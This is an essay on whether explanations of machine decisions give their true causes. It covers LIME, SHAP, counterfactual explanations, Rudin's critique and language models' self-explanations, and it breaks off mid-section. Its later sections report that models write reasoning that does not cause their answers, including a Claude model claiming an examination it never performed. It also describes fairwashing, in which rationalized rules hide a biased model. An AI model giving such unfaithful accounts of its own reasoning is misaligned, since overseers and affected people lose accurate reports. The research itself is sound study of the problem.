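# Whether explanations of machine decisions give the actual reasons

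## Making a decision and explaining it

Computer programs now help decide who gets a loan and which defendants wait in jail for their trial, and they answer questions on almost any subject. The people affected often want to know why a program gave the answer it did. Most of these programs rely on numbers set by a training procedure, sometimes billions of them, rather than on rules that a person wrote. No one can find the reason for a decision simply by reading those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, develop methods that produce explanations for these decisions. Such an explanation may be clear and convincing without giving the reasons that actually produced the decision.

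The process that explains a machine's decision may have little to do with the process that made it. The decision process is the computation that turned a particular input into an output, such as facts about an applicant into a refusal. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that people's processes for deciding and explaining may also be distinct. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected cases of people giving sincere but false accounts of their own choices. Researchers can at least inspect a machine's decision process directly.

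### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It takes in each case as a list of features, such as income, age and number of late payments, and combines them by arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes, using a procedure that adjusts the weights to minimize errors. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani trained one using a dataset of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each and a label recording whether the person had fled or committed a new crime. It was right about 83 percent of the time on defendants not included in its training data.

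Training of this kind favours features that correlate with the outcome, whether or not they cause it. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The records did show that pattern, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An engineer can spot such a pattern in a small classifier by reading the weights. But a neural network processes the features through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called an activation, which has no obvious meaning and becomes the input to the next layer.

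A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the network computes an activation at each layer and converts the last one into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure, in which the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A chatbot generates both its answer and its explanation of that answer this way, and the penalty does not measure whether the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that further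 training on human feedback pushes the text towards the patterns of human reasoning, which makes it more convincing but not more accurate about the model.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the final answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the answer given by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed during the reasoning in only 32 percent of queries. The reasoning may often not be the cause of the answer, even though it comes first.

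### From the rule itself to a story about it

Sometimes the decision rule is itself the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. If a 22-year-old with two prior offences asks why the model predicted her arrest, the second condition is the whole answer, and she can check it. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

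When the rule is too large to read, an engineer can compute an explanation from it. One method removes a single feature or word from the input, runs the model again and records how far the score drops. Repeating this for every part of the input produces a feature attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each part affected the score. Madsen and colleagues instead build the explanation into the model. In their Steerling-8B, the score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The model already computes these contributions when it produces the score, so an engineer can read them out directly.

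A person or another program may also write the explanation afterwards to fit the outcome. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a separate model turns the state of play into words. The designers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output sounds like a player's reasons regardless of what the first model computed. *Rationalization* (2017) openly takes this approach with a program that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. The method produces the explanation a human would have given for the same move, with no guarantee that it reveals how the program chose it.

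An explanation is post hoc when a process separate from the one that made the decision produces it afterwards. Composed stories are post hoc, and so are most attributions, since the engineer performs the removals, not the model. The term "rationalization" is narrower and means a plausible explanation built to fit a decision already reached on other grounds. *Recon* (2026), which concerns models of people's behaviour, explains why fitting the outcome is weak evidence that an explanation gives the actual reason. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, as do many other stories. A writer who already knows the order can pick any of them without contradicting it.

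Rationalization can be intended to mislead, but it need not be. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses "rationalization" for a deliberate procedure in which someone searches for simple rule lists that reproduce most of an unfair model's decisions while looking fairer, then shows one of them to the auditor. Explanations given before a decision can also be inaccurate. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the sub-questions that would determine a decision. The forecasts had little relation to the sub-questions that mattered when the models worked through the decision many times.

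### Faithful and plausible

Researchers had long described explanations as "faithful" or "plausible", often without distinguishing the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called for a clear separation. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that led to the model's output. In practice, a faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision.

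An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain and gives as its reason that the god of thunder is angry. No one would accept this over an account of air pressure and cloud. But if the system based its forecast on such a belief, that explanation is faithful, and its designers badly need to know about it. The opposite case is easier to produce. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) considers an image classifier with a text generator attached, which might justify a label with "because it eats meat". This is a sensible thing to say about a carnivore, but an ordinary photograph of the animal contains no information about its diet.

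Plausibility and faithfulness vary independently, so asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful, and give the example of an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

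Building the explanation into the decision process helps, but it does not guarantee that the explanation gives the actual reasons. A later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines models made of two parts. A selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are faithful in a strict sense, because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could determine the verdict itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test whether the positions carried such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on them without the words. For one such model, it recovered the verdict on IMDB film reviews 69 percent of the time, where guessing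 would give 50. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but a reader who takes the selected words to be the evidence may be misreading the explanation, even though it is faithful in the strict sense.

### The flagged postcode

Matching a program's decisions is different from explaining them. Suppose a lender runs 100 loan applications through a program. The program refuses all fifty applicants who live in a postcode it flags and approves the other fifty. It uses no other information, but income in the area closely follows the postcode.

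| | Low income | Adequate income |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode | 45 applicants, all refused | 5 applicants, all refused |
| Other postcodes | 5 applicants, all approved | 45 applicants, all approved |

Someone who saw only incomes and outcomes would find that the program refused 90 percent of applicants with low incomes and 10 percent of those with adequate ones. The rule "refuse if income is low" reproduces 45 of the 50 refusals and 45 of the 50 approvals. Aïvodji and colleagues call the share of matching decisions fidelity, so the rule's fidelity is 0.9. A letter giving low income as the reason would also seem right to most refused applicants, since 45 of the 50 do have low incomes.

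Raising an applicant's income and rerunning the program changes none of the hundred outcomes, while switching the postcode between flagged and unflagged changes all of them. An altered input used in this way, to test whether the decision would have been different, is called a counterfactual. Madsen and colleagues base their definition of faithfulness on such interventions: an attribution is faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone alters the feature it identifies. They also require that the altered input be of a kind the model's training covered, since the model's response to a bizarre input may reveal little about its response to ordinary ones. An adequate income in the flagged postcode is not bizarre, since five applicants had one. The low-income explanation wrongly predicts that a higher income would reverse the refusal.

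In the lender's own records, the only evidence against the income rule is the ten cases where it and the program disagree. Every other applicant fits both accounts. If income followed postcode perfectly, there would be no such cases, and the false rule would match all 100 decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such a perfect match is possible with an example in which two inputs always have the same value. The classifier uses only one of them and the explanation refers only to the other, yet the explanation always matches the classifier's decisions. They also came close to a perfect match with real data. The bail classifier they trained used race and gender, and they constructed two sets of rules that mention neither but still matched it on 97.3 and 98.2 percent of the held-back defendants.

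How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks an explanation is for. Rudin holds that any separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be the model itself, and that an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time cannot be trusted. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), however, argues that imperfect approximations can still give justified scientific understanding. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) holds that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth, provided it is relevant and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because strict faithfulness will probably never be found.

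These positions are reasonable, but they don't justify the low-income story. An account that names the three weightiest of forty factors approximates the causes, while the low-income story gives the wrong cause for all fifty refusals, including the 45 it predicts correctly. It also fails Besold and Uckelman's own requirement about informed action, since an applicant who acted on it by earning more money would be refused again.

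### Ways an account can fail

The low-income letter names a false cause that makes the lender look better, but a false explanation can also make the decision-maker look worse. Rudin discusses the analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model that depended on race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that never used race could have produced much the same scores. Rudin argues that the fitted model could not show whether COMPAS depended on race.

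An explanation can also be accurate but leave out a real cause. Suppose the lender changes its program so that it refuses people who live in the flagged postcode and already have another loan. A letter citing only the other loan would pass the test that the low-income letter failed, because paying off that loan would turn the refusal into an approval. But the letter omits the postcode, even though someone with the same debts just outside it would be approved. Madsen and colleagues describe a subtler omission that could affect models like their own. A component labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The numbers attached to it would correctly predict the effect of turning the component down, but the label would still omit the gender information.

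An explanation can also be right by luck, as it would be if a clerk at the lender had never seen the program but believed that banks always discriminate by neighbourhood. He would tell every refused applicant that their postcode was the reason. He would be correct in all fifty cases, and checking his statements against how the program works would find no mistakes. But he would have said the same if the program had used income instead. His explanation matches the decision process without depending on it, so applicants would be no better protected if the lender changed its rule.

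### Predicting, narrating, identifying the source

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, offers a way to keep these successes and failures apart. Wang's subject is language models that explain human decisions, such as which of two gambles a person will take, but the distinction carries over to machine decisions without much strain. It separates three achievements that evaluations often run together:

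- Predicting a decision means getting the choice right on new cases, and accuracy is sufficient evidence for it.
- Generating a rationale means producing a coherent and plausible account of the choice. Readers can judge that.
- Explaining a decision means identifying what produced or shaped it, and neither accuracy nor readers' approval can establish this.

A system can do both of the weaker tasks well without doing the strong one. Wang describes the result as "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator". An example is the low-income rule combined with a well-written refusal letter.

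Wang's main rival is the view that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible rationale is enough to count as an explanation. Wang replies that a system can pass the same evaluation without tracking anything about the source of the decision. For example, a language model might predict a person's choice between gambles and write that the person was averse to losses. A program that sees the predicted choice and attaches a familiar term from a psychology textbook would produce the same sentence. To tell the two apart, Wang proposes that researchers first state what the explanation is supposed to be right about, in this case a special sensitivity to losses. They would then change something that matters only if the explanation is right, such as whether the same sums appear as gains or as losses. Wang also cautions against confusing explanations of people with explanations of machines,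 because a text could be faithful to the language model's own computation and still be wrong about the person.

Equivalent experiments are often much easier with machine decisions. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision under the same conditions with one fact changed, but anyone with access to the lender's program can do this in seconds, and can change the program as well as the application. They can also catch the clerk this way, by switching the rule from postcode to income, showing him a new batch of refusals, and asking him the reason for them.

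## Explanations fitted to a model from outside

Someone who cannot read the code of the lender's program can still learn a lot about the program by changing an application and running it again. Several of the most influential explanation methods work this way. They use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they apply to a neural network as readily as to a one-line rule. But a model with dozens of features has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so whoever runs the method must choose which changes to make and how to summarize the results. These choices affect the explanation, although they played no part in the decision.

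### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one decision at a time. It fits a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that imitates a complex one, and the surrogate's workings then serve as the explanation. The surrogate only has to match the model on inputs close to the one in question, where even a very complicated model may behave simply. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts posts from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why it labelled a particular post "atheism", an engineer takes six steps:

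1. Choose the units of the explanation. For text these are usually words, each present or absent, even if the classifier works with something less readable. For images they are patches of similar pixels. This choice is the engineer's.
2. Make altered copies of the post by deleting words at random. The engineer chooses how many copies to make, often several thousand, and what "deleted" means. In an image, for instance, a missing patch might turn grey.
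3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism". These numbers come from the model.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The engineer chooses σ and the way of measuring distance.
5. Fit a linear model, which predicts the classifier's output by adding up a coefficient for each word present. The fitting procedure minimizes the weighted sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs. The engineer has decided that the surrogate will be linear and how many words it may use.
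6. Read off the coefficients. A large positive one means that, among these copies, the word pushed the output towards "atheism".

The explanation can be very useful. This classifier labeled 94 percent of the held-back posts correctly, but LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset and would do badly on posts from elsewhere, which no one would have suspected from its accuracy score.

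Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. A linear surrogate may also fit poorly if the model is highly non-linear even near the original input.

The lender's program shows how this happens. Under the original postcode rule, if the altered copies switch postcode and income between their two values, a coefficient of 1 for the flagged postcode and 0 for low income reproduces every decision, whatever the weights. Under the changed rule, the program refuses only people who live in the flagged postcode and also have another loan. A refused applicant then has four possible copies: the original, one with a different postcode, one without the other loan, and one with both changes. The program refuses only the original.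 If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives the postcode and the loan coefficients of 0.5 each. If the engineer makes σ so small that the copy with both changes hardly counts, each coefficient rises to nearly 1, even though the program and the application are unchanged.

An engineer can at least measure how well the surrogate fits. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this fit for a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a typical person, the linear surrogate accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the classifier's output across the altered copies, or 62 percent under LIME's default settings. In such cases, the coefficients describe a model that behaves noticeably differently from the real one.

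### Shapley values and SHAP

Another feature attribution method, SHAP, uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which treats features as the team members and the model's output as the earnings.

Imagine knowing nothing about an applicant and then learning her features one at a time. Each new fact moves the output one would expect from the model, and that feature gets the credit for the move. The size of the move can depend on what one knew already, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

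φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the output someone would expect if they knew only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The values for all the features add up to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output.

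Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula has three properties at once: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes v as given. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so whoever explains the model has to choose what to put in its place.

The postcode rule shows how much an explanation depends on how the engineer fills in missing features. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 0.5, because the program refuses half of the applicants. To explain the refusal of one of the 45 refused applicants with a low income, the engineer could fill in a missing feature with values from all 100 applicants, which amounts to varying the features independently, or only from applicants who share the features already known.

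| Known about the applicant | Features varied independently | Filled in from applicants who share the known features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flagged postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where income is known and postcode is not. Half of all applicants live in the flagged postcode, which gives 0.5. Among applicants with low incomes, 45 of the 50 do, which gives 0.9.

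With two features there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. In each line below, the first term is the feature's credit when it comes first and the second is its credit when it comes second. Varying the features independently gives:

- Postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Income: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Filling in from matching applicants gives:

- Postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3
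- Income: ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between this refusal and the average. In the second pair, income gets two-fifths of the credit, although the program never reads it.

Independent variation shows which inputs the program's output depends on. Filling in from matching applicants instead measures how much each fact would help an outsider forecast the decision. Income does help, since learning that an applicant has a low income raises the chance of refusal from 0.5 to 0.9. The difference is starker for one of the five refused applicants with adequate incomes. Independent variation again gives postcode 0.5 and income 0. Filling in from matching applicants gives postcode 0.7 and income −0.2, as if her income had counted in her favour, although the program treated her exactly as it treated the first woman.

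Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call these the interventional and observational versions, and argue that each has its uses. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one at a time in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The observational ranking included features that the model didn't use but that correlated with ones it did, and changing those had no effect on the prediction.

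The result was the opposite when Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model trained on such data tends to rely on one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and that gene may not be one that affects the response. The observational version spreads credit across the group, and it recovered more of the 40 genes. This version can also show that a model's inputs carry information about a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

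The interventional version has its own drawback: varying features independently produces applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's output for them may mean little. But a refused applicant who wants to know what the program used still needs the interventional answer. She can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version she has. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values observationally, then simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent. On the postcode rule, their definition gives 0.3 and 0.2, while their simplified calculation gives 0.5 and 0.

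Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed methods of this kind in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. LIME needs a definition of nearby inputs, SHAP needs a definition of a missing feature, and others need an input to compare against, such as an all-black image. Krishna and colleagues, cited in the survey, compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

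Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually a badly posed question, since the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right for a reader who hasn't said what she wants to know. But the refused applicant has asked what the program used, and an income value of 0.2 is the wrong answer to that question.

### Counterfactual explanations

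An applicant may care less about how much each feature counted than about what would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving her a statement of this form: the lender refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that is close to the real input x and gets the desired output y′. The search minimizes:

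λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, so the first term penalizes missing the desired output, y′. The second term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ step by step, giving the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, since there may be many solutions.

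The model supplies f, but the explainer chooses the desired output, which values the features may take, and how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted a below-average result. They ask what would have made the prediction average.

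| How the search measured distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, without rescaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, rescaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, rescaled by each feature's typical deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible. The first search produced it because grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a large change in grades counted as small. The last search changed only the exam score, and Wachter and colleagues prefer it because a short list of changes is easier to understand. All three statements describe the same network correctly.

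The main strength of counterfactual explanations is that anyone with access to the model can check them by running it on the altered input, so a properly computed counterfactual is true of the model. But it can leave out a lot. For Black students with below-average predictions, the search changed both the exam score and the race, which revealed that the network's output depended on race. For white students it never changed race, although the same network had assessed them. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of a protected characteristic from a counterfactual is no evidence that it was irrelevant. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one.

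The search also treats features as if each could change alone, but someone who raises her income by changing careers will also have spent less time with her current employer, which the model may count against her. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. A model's owner might tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have been enough, but whether that is a small change depends on her circumstances, which the database may not record.

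### How closely attributions track a model

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on models that were about equally accurate. They had no known correct explanations to compare against, so they checked relationships that should hold if an attribution is faithful. For example, changing a feature with a high attribution should move the prediction more than changing one with a low attribution.

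Researchers trained 85 models of six kinds on California house prices, using eight features, and another 85 on quality ratings of red wines, using eleven. For each dataset they kept the models whose error was within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test cases and compared the change in each prediction with the attributions.

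| | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wines | LIME, wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the effects of the top two features were out of proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would give a rank correlation of about 0, so both methods picked up real information about the models. The sizes of the attributions were much less reliable than their order. If income is shown as counting twice as much as age, for example, the factor of two is not very reliable. Low attributions were not fully reliable either, since 26 to 33 percent of the features that the methods marked as irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the permitted amount.

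Some of these failures may come from a mismatch between the test and the method. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An applicant of average age therefore gets an age attribution of 0, even if the model is very sensitive to age. The test would then count a shift in her age as a violation. LIME's coefficients are closer to what the test measures, which may be why LIME did somewhat better on the houses.

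Spieker and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and found that SHAP sometimes ranked different features first for two models. If that reflected a real difference, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. That was not the case in 76 percent of such comparisons for houses and 66 percent for wines. An auditor who chooses between two models based on their explanations could be relying on differences that the explanation method created.

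An attribution can also go wrong by crediting a feature because it fits the model's output, whether or not it helped to produce that output. This error is called explanatory inversion, and it amounts to rationalization. The 0.2 for income is an example, since it reflects only how well income predicts refusals. On synthetic datasets, whose designers know which features matter, both LIME and SHAP are prone to inversion with tables, images and text. The problem is worst when irrelevant features correlate with the outcome. One remedy is to alter the features that the explanation names, run the model again, and correct the attribution if the output does not change.

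Even the format of the data can change the numbers in an explanation. Patel trained the census classifier on exact ages and then left it unchanged. He then grouped ages into three, five or ten bands, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their band, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people. LIME and SHAP both rely on random sampling, so he also measured how much their results varied when he changed only the random seed.

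The age attribution from SHAP changed by 2.4 to 59 times its normal variation, depending on the arrangement of bands. LIME's changed by more than its normal variation in only two of the six arrangements, partly because its normal variation is so large. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people. With the coarsest bands, 94 percent of people had a large change in their SHAP age attribution but kept the same predicted class.

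This is less alarming than it sounds, because the attribution ought to change somewhat when the classifier is given different data. With three age bands of equal width, it treats everyone under 41 as if they were about 29. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. But a lender that groups ages for convenience would give applicants different figures for how much their age mattered, and its usual accuracy checks would show almost no change.

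These problems can all arise even when everyone involved is honest. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not rely on separate explanations of complex models. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that complex models don't offer enough benefit to justify using them. She calls it a myth that a model people can read must be less accurate, as many researchers assume, at least for data organized into meaningful features such as age or number of arrests.

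Her evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. After the team fixed these, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

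Complexity also causes mistakes. People have to enter survey answers for COMPAS, a risk score with more than 130 factors, and if they get 1 percent of the entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though the omission would be easy to see in a short list of rules. She would call approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". She also suggests a rule against using an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists.

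She concedes that readable models take more work. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, and building one requires people who know the subject. Companies also have little reason to make them, since it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She argues that avoiding a flawed decision about someone's liberty is worth the analyst's extra time.

The first reply to Rudin is that simple models are sometimes less accurate. In the experiments by Spieker and colleagues, no linear model came within 15 percent of the lowest error on either dataset, even when it could use squares and cubes of the features. All the models that did were built from many decision trees. This is evidence against the claim that simple models are always as accurate as complex ones, but Rudin doesn't claim that. The 85 candidate models also included no short rule lists or points-based scores,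 and nobody improved the data after studying a first model, which is how Rudin got her own gains. Her position looks strong for loans and bail, where anyone who wants to use a complex model should have to show that it does better. It is much weaker for language models, because no short list of rules can do what they do.

The other reply accepts that post hoc explanations are inaccurate but denies that this makes them worthless. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) rejects critics' charge that they are "fool's gold". In it, Oh compares them to idealizations in science. Physicists learn from models with frictionless surfaces because they know that real surfaces have friction and roughly when it matters. Similarly, a simplified account of a model can give real understanding to someone who knows where the account is inaccurate. Oh adds that readable models are themselves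 simplifications of the world, so their defenders cannot object to simplification as such.

The comparison with readable models doesn't quite work. Rudin's three rules may describe only crudely who gets arrested again, but they show exactly why the model predicted an arrest, because they are the whole model. A surrogate can be wrong about why the model made its prediction, which is what the defendant is asking. The condition that users know where the explanation departs from the model is also hard to meet. A physicist can measure friction, but a refused applicant with a list of SHAP values cannot tell which version of SHAP produced them, or whether the features vary independently in the lender's data. The defence works best for experts who can check an explanation against the model before relying on it.

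### True of the model and true of the world

Scientists often use a model only as an instrument and want an explanation of it to tell them about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model cannot do this alone. Accuracy concerns only the model's outputs, and faithfulness concerns only whether the explanation matches the model, so neither establishes that the model reaches its outputs the way nature produces the outcomes.

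Their main example is a set of neural networks that other researchers trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources as the training images. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show left and right. The maps were faithful about the markers. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where that pattern did not hold, the networks lost about half of their performance.

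Someone who took the maps as a guide to the disease would have concluded that the markers were a symptom. No one would make that mistake, but only because people already know what the markers are. If an equally faithful map highlighted an unfamiliar gene or protein, readers would have no such knowledge to warn them. The same problem arises with the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because a faithful explanation would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

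Testing at more hospitals helps only with patterns that vary between them. The way a patient is positioned for the X-ray, for example, might correlate with the diagnosis at every hospital. A model that relied on positioning and a model that relied on the disease could then make the same predictions for every patient examined. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need outside knowledge of where the pattern breaks, such as a ward that images every patient in the same position. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that scientists judge the hypothesis against what they already know or test it.

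## Reasons a language model writes for its own answers

Asking a language model to explain its own answer is easier than using LIME or SHAP, which require someone to run a model many times and summarize the results. The explanation the model writes is called a self-explanation. If a lender used a chatbot to assess applications, a refused applicant could type "why?" and get a fluent paragraph within seconds. The same network writes both the answer and the explanation, but how far the explanation can draw on inside knowledge of the answer depends partly on which the network wrote first.

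### Before the answer, after it, or in a new conversation

A language model has no separate procedure for looking up why it chose an earlier token. Within a conversation, it can use activations from earlier positions when it processes a new token, so some information about how it reached its answer may still be available. But the usual training doesn't test whether an explanation uses that information.

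Suppose the lender's chatbot writes "refuse" and then gives low income as the reason. The stated reason cannot have caused the refusal, because the chatbot wrote the refusal first. Instead, the refusal influences the reason, since the word "refuse" is part of the input from which the model generates its reasons. If the model had been made to continue from "approve", it would probably have written reasons for approving.

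If the chatbot writes its reasons first, they become part of the input that produces the answer, so they can cause it. But as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, the order of the text does not prove that they did. The network's activations may already favour "refuse" by the time it has read the application, in which case the reasons lead up to that answer without causing it. They could still happen to be faithful if they name the factors that did determine the answer.

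The applicant could also paste the application and the refusal into a new conversation and ask for the reasons there. The activations from the original run are gone. The network will compute similar ones if it processes the same text, but its only record of the earlier decision is what she pasted, so it is in much the same position as any other reader of the transcript.

A reader can still find flaws in a model's written reasoning from the text alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the competition problem of finding every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model correctly answered that only n = 1 works. Its written reasoning tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, and then stated that a "careful examination of the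 constraints" ruled out every larger n, though the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified that step as an obviously invalid deduction. Recognizing the flaw took skill at reading proofs but no memory of writing this one, since a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the original judge on 98.3 percent of such steps.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

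The best-known example of a false self-explanation is a sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. They traced which internal components influenced which others on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two pathways running in parallel:

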